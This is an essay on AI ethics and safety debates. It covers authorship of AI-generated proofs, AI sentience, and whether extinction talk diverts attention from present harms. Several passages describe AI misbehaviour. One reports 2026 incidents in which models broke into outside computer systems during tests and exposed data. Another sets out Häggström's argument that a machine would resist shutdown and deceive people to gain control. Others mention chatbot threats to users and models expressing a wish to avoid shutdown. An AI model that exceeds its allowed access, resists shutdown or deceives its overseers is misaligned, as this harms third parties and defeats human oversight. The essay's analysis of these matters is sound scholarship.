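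Several mathematicians declined to sign the Declaration because they believe an AI system can sometimes deserve authorship of a valid proof it generated. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* replies that the Declaration takes a political position on authorship and does not deduce it from a universal concept of the author. Hull had said much the same about authorship in general three years earlier. But agreeing that the choice is political doesn't settle which choice to make, and Hull's two concerns favor different choices.

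OpenAI's practice closely resembles Hull's example of the programmer whose code belongs to Microsoft. The company's May 2026 paper on the Erdős unit distance problem in geometry listed only "OpenAI" as its author. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI asked people not to single out the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, because the achievement was company-wide. A company can answer for mistakes, so this arrangement provides fairly good accountability.

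It does worse at showing who contributed. Rodrigo Ochigame, who helped organize the workshop behind the Declaration, complains in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that results like this one raise worries about closed access and poor attribution of related ideas. In Scientific American, Sloman quotes a complaint that AI developers use the work of mathematicians who never agreed to contribute. Crediting the AI system would have the same weakness and would also present the system as the origin of the proof, which Hull warns against. Still, readers who knew which company had made the system could complain to that company.

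A rule that only humans may sign also has problems. Leiden University (2026) raises the possibility of a proof by an algorithm that no one fully understands. A mathematician who signed such a proof would be in much the same position as the pharmacist with 12 seconds per conversation. If the proof is fully formalized, a computer can check it line by line, so nobody has to take her word that it is correct. But the proof checker doesn't check whether the proof reuses another person's idea without credit, and someone still has to answer for that.

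Human bylines can also hide contributors. Uebel and Hamamra (2026) argue in *Authorship After Generative AI* that creative work has always depended on archives, infrastructure and labour that the idea of the solitary author conceals. On that view, a detailed statement of who and what contributed to a paper would address Hull's first concern better than any choice of byline.

### If a machine could suffer

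Hull's reasons for withholding the label concern its effects on people. Ladak (2023), in *What Would Qualify an Artificial Intelligence for Moral Standing?*, starts from the premise that any sentient AI should have moral standing, meaning that people should give it moral consideration for its own sake. If so, a chatbot that could suffer would have a claim to that consideration even if recognizing the claim complicated lawsuits and benefited its manufacturer. Hull's arguments would show that recognition had drawbacks, but not that the chatbot had no claim.

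Hull's question about the effects of calling something sentient also applies to denying that it is, since denial can cause harm too. Descartes held that animals were "mere machines", and *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* points out that people have justified cruelty to animals by claiming that only humans have souls. Companies can also have commercial reasons to favor either answer. Closer To Truth's *If a computer could speak we could not understand it* describes a filmed discussion of AI sentience among Anthropic employees as partly a marketing campaign. But Google, which denied that LaMDA was sentient, would have had trouble running it as a product if every experiment had required LaMDA's consent.

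Uncertainty about sentience strengthens the objection. Hansen (2023), in *On the Existence of Robot Zombies and our Ethical Obligations to AI*, warns that people may never know whether such programs are sentient, although their moral status depends on it. Hull also calls the problem intractable, and takes this as a reason to regulate without solving it. But without knowing whether a system is sentient, nobody can be sure that it isn't suffering.

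Hull's best reply, as reconstructed here, is that protecting a system is separate from holding it responsible. The law forbids cruelty to dogs, but when a dog bites someone, it can make the owner pay. Lawmakers could likewise require inexpensive precautions, such as letting a model end conversations that might distress it, and leave all the liability with companies. Walton defends the point about responsibility in *The Decision No One Authored*, arguing that someone must answer for a decision whether or not the machine involved is conscious.

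Hull says that AI systems should not be treated as conscious, but this reply supports only the narrower rule that no company should escape liability by pointing to its product's supposed mind. The narrower rule is easier to defend. The Cartesian question still matters under it, because precautions can be burdensome. If switching a model off might harm it, a legislator deciding whether to restrict the practice would need some estimate of whether the model can feel.

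## Present harms, existential risk and longtermism

In a November 2024 interview, Hull listed problems with AI that he thought people were neglecting. The first was equity. Governments and companies use AI to decide who gets welfare benefits or credit, and Hull warned that these systems will further marginalize already marginalized people unless someone works to prevent it. "It's already happening," he added. The second was privacy, because companies can infer more and more about a person from data, rightly or wrongly. He also named intellectual property, which he called a "sleeper issue", and said Google's AI answers often look like plagiarism of one of the top search results.

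Hull said industry self-regulation would not solve these problems, but found it harder to say what would. He wants quite a bit of actual regulation and a better public understanding of what AI is good for. He thinks the history of privacy regulation offers useful lessons because many of its strategies haven't worked.

Hull recommended two books. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* is a series of case studies about algorithms in social services, and he finds it sobering because things go wrong even when the people involved mean well. Her cases also suggest that self-regulation can fail even if companies are sincere. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* compares the AI industry to mining and follows it from lithium to training data.

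Hull expects AI to be very important "even once you get past the hype", and he is optimistic about its use in medical research.

Searches have found no remark by Hull on existential risk, longtermism or the open letters of 2023, although an old New APPS post may contain one. He does know some of the safety literature. *Unlearning Descartes* cites a Time report on threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to users, and a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues that tested, among other things, whether language models express a wish to avoid being shut down.

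Critics of extinction talk make three independent accusations against it. They say it diverts attention from present harms, serves AI companies, and turns political choices into technical ones. Hull's articles give the most support to the accusation about technical framing, which closely resembles his complaint about sentience. They give some support to the accusation about companies, but offer no evidence of diversion. In the interview, he says only that present harms get too little attention, and doesn't blame people who worry about extinction.

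### Does extinction talk crowd out present harms?

A 2023 editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. AlgorithmWatch argues more mildly that superintelligence gets outsized attention while highly capable models already need urgent governance.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, replies in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that nobody has shown that attention works this way. He points out that the diversion claim assumes a fixed pool of attention and money, and that the pool may grow.

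Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, with $3 million for safety and $7 million for ethics. If the budget is fixed, every extra dollar for safety comes out of ethics. But if alarm about extinction persuades the board to raise the budget to $16 million and split it equally, ethics gets $8 million. That is $1 million more than before, although its share has dropped from 70% to 50%. Whether this counts as diversion depends on whether one measures shares or dollars.

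Häggström cites two preliminary studies. Grunewald (2023) looked at various measures of attention and funding after the open letters of spring 2023 and found that AI ethics gained substantially during the rest of the year. But ChatGPT had recently made every AI topic more popular, so the letters may not have caused the gains. Friedrich (2023) ran an experiment in which people who first read about safety concerns became more supportive of work on ethics problems.

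Hoes and Gilardi (2025) later ran much larger experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruiting 10,800 people through the online platform Prolific between February and June 2024. Their first study had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else read five headlines with short introductions, all on the same topic, which was either existential threats, immediate risks or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

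Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Those who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also diverted concern, ratings of the immediate risks should have fallen.

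| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The adjustment corrects for the number of hypotheses, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 in advance. With a 5% threshold, 69 tests of effects that don't exist would produce three or four false positives on average. The only negative estimate in the table narrowly misses the threshold after adjustment, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The one clearly significant effect is an increase in concern. In the third study, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing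 immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public stop caring about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, saying that the diversion claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

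Her caution is right, because the experiments measured concern, which is not scarce the way money and time are. A participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a newspaper has only one front page and a legislature has limited hours for hearings. *Big bang, low bar* notes, in a reply to the Nature editorial, that existential risk had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Testing for diversion in governments would mean counting hearings, grants and laws.

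The money for AI safety may also have come from causes other than AI ethics. Crary (2023) reports that groups affiliated with effective altruism had attracted pledges in the tens of billions of dollars. Their donors began with global poverty and farm animals, so if a donor had not funded AI safety, the money might well have bought mosquito nets. That would be a serious loss for children at risk of malaria, but it would not have taken money from AI ethics.

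Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about human extinction have not produced sustained public mobilization, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect the end of humanity with their own lives. Public concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. On this account, people who want the public to demand regulation have a practical reason to talk about harms to everyday life, even if their own main worry is extinction.

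### Whether the danger is real

Häggström thinks the dispute depends even more on whether the existential risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, whom he counts among the AI ethicists, has called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, there is a strong case for moving the money elsewhere, but if the risk is real, safety research is essential even if it takes some attention from other problems.

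His own argument that the risk is real has three premises. It is possible to build a machine vastly better than people at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. Developers could build one fairly soon. Unless they make sure its goals fit human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

For the first premise, Häggström argues that evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, which is unlikely to have found the best possible design. For the third, he relies on two ideas from the AI safety literature. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to keep itself running and to acquire resources. For example, a machine whose only goal was to sell as many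 train tickets as possible could not sell any after someone switched it off. Häggström adds that such a machine would not need robots, because it could deceive people into acting for it.

The third premise needs the most support. Häggström defends it partly by saying that only a minuscule fraction of all possible values give priority to human welfare. But developers train their systems on human writing and human feedback rather than choosing values at random, which presumably makes the odds much better than that fraction suggests. How much better is unclear, partly because, as Hull writes, language models pick up norms in training that nobody has stated. Hull does not connect this with loss of control, and a chatbot that reassures people too readily is very different from one that seeks power. But if developers instil minor values without meaning to, they can't be sure that the major values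 they have instilled are only the ones they intended.

Häggström also complains that AI ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely explain where the argument for it fails. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) does examine each step of the argument, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and also treats the whole thesis as an ideological distraction from corporate power. According to El Louadi, two 2025 works, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assert that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This overstates the claim made in *AI 2027*, since people keep control in one of its two endings.

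The argument can deserve attention without being conclusive. The title *Big bang, low bar* sums up the standard risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths. These researchers have no track record in forecasting extinctions, so their estimate may be far too high, but even if it is 50 times too high, the expected death toll is still eight million.

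This calculation counts only people alive now. Häggström suggests dropping the label "long-term" for these risks, since many estimates now put the decisive breakthroughs less than ten years away. A welfare claimant in her thirties has a stake in the disputes over both present harms and existential risk.

The principle has limits too. It is a reason to investigate a danger, and doesn't show that any particular precaution would work.

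### Who gains from the warnings

The literary scholar James O'Sullivan finds it suspicious that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are also building it. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes an essay in which he says that such forecasts come from "particular corridors of power" and have little basis in scientific consensus.

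Hull's objection to treating AI systems as conscious could plausibly extend to stories in which "superintelligence" threatens humanity, though he has not made this argument about extinction himself. By focusing on the machine, such stories can also hide the interests of the company that decided to build it and the investors who decided to fund it.

The charge is weaker when critics say that companies raise the alarm *in order to* distract people. Häggström calls such claims conspiracy theories. Even a hostile critic's history counts against the crudest version of them, because it shows that people were worrying about uncontrollable AI years before OpenAI existed. Crary (2026) reports in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* that Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, partly to study the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that Toby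 Ord was working with him by 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Ord and William MacAskill gave their movement that name.

Crary also argues that effective altruism grew out of discussions of topics related to artificial general intelligence, and that its ability to raise money came from its ties to AI. This supports the idea that wealthy people in technology may have decided which fears got funding for institutes and salaries, even though the companies didn't invent the fear of existential risk. Their influence over funding wouldn't change how large the danger is.

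Häggström noticed that ethics researchers often ask safety researchers to withdraw from the public debate, while the reverse hardly ever happens. He seems to count this in favour of the safety side. But one would also expect this pattern if safety researchers already had most of the attention, because people with funding and invitations to Downing Street have little reason to complain that others are getting too much of it.

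### Inevitability and the people of the future

AI ethicists and safety researchers both have grounds to object to claims that superintelligence is inevitable. AlgorithmWatch complains that many leading proponents of AI make this assumption. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that his company now knows how to build artificial general intelligence. It also quotes MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who write that the useful mental work AI models can do is increasing more than twentyfold each year, and that current trends would have to "effectively grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual.

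Twentyfold growth a year is startling, since it comes to 8,000-fold in three years. But the trend results from decisions by companies to spend money on larger training runs, by investors to lend it to them, and by governments to approve the power lines. A forecast that they will keep making these decisions may be correct, but it doesn't show that they must. O'Sullivan makes this point when he says that people who accept such systems as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build them.

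This is depoliticizing in Hull's sense because it treats a choice that some people make, and others have to live with, as a fact about technology. Some work on alignment invites the same complaint. An engineer can ask how to make a system do what people want without asking *which* people, although a landlord and his tenant may want opposite things from it. Similar worries appear outside the extinction debate. In *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)*, posted in June, boyd (2026) introduced a paper written with Janet Vertesi, Alex Taylor and Ben Shestakofsky. They try to separate the technical systems called AI from the political and economic project that sustains them, and in their subtitle they warn against "decoys" in the pursuit of accountability.

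But talk of extinction can also have the opposite effect. The 2023 letter calling for a pause said that labs could and should stop. Häggström reports a growing feeling among safety researchers that solving alignment is no longer enough and that someone may have to slow the technology down. A demand to stop a company from building something is as political as any demand in AI ethics. So the charge of depoliticizing applies to people who present superintelligence as inevitable, but mostly not to those who want a law against building it.

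Longtermism also raises a problem of representation, which Hobbes's example of the bridge helps to describe, though Hull has not used it this way. People who don't exist yet can't vote, sue or choose a representative, so anyone who speaks for them needs authority from somebody else, as the bridge's overseer does. A foundation that speaks for 10⁴⁰ future people has only the authority that living people have given it. If it concludes that future people's interests outweigh those of a woman whose benefits an algorithm has just stopped, she can reasonably question its authority to speak for them.

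That is an objection to self-appointed representatives. It doesn't show that future people have no claims, just as the bridge's inability to speak doesn't show that nobody should repair it. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a law that its elected parliament can amend. A longtermist could accept the whole bridge argument and still campaign for more such offices.

### Incidents and a proposed slowdown in 2026

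Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their AI models had got into real outside computer systems during tests. The incidents make it harder to call every worry about control speculative, because the models acted outside the limits their developers had intended and outsiders bore the consequences. They don't show that AI will escape human control for good, and people's mistakes in setting up the tests contributed to some of them.

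They also make the two fields harder to separate. When an AI system breaks into a database of medical records and exposes them, the incident is both a failure of control, which concerns safety researchers, and a breach, which concerns privacy scholars. Both groups want to know who let it happen, and the harm to patients is the same whichever field studies it.

Hull's doubts about self-regulation apply to how companies handle incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the scope of this duty is uncertain and depends heavily on one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software library, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian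 government health portal. The Institute argues that a broader reading of the duty and stronger incentives to report voluntarily would keep regulators better informed. Someone who shares Hull's view of industry would trust the broader duty more than the voluntary incentives.

That September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In November Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading labs and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry comes to control the officials who are supposed to police it. Critics on the left had long suspected the companies of using talk of extinction for their own benefit,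 and now a member of an administration keen on AI was making much the same accusation.

Sacks's suspicion has some basis, because established labs could afford a rule requiring outside audits more easily than newcomers could. If an audit costs $10 million, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of a newcomer that earns $20 million. Drug trials and aircraft inspections are also easier for established companies to afford, yet few people would abolish them for that reason. And a company that only wanted to impress investors with the power of its product would have little reason to ask for a law that let officials stop its next training run.

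In principle, the plan also meets Hull's objection to self-regulation, because it would give outsiders legal power over the labs. Whether it did so in practice would depend on who wrote the tests, who could see the results and whether officials ever used their power to refuse approval. The plan would also address only some of Hull's concerns, since it might stop a dangerous training run but would not help a family whose benefits a much simpler program had wrongly cut off.
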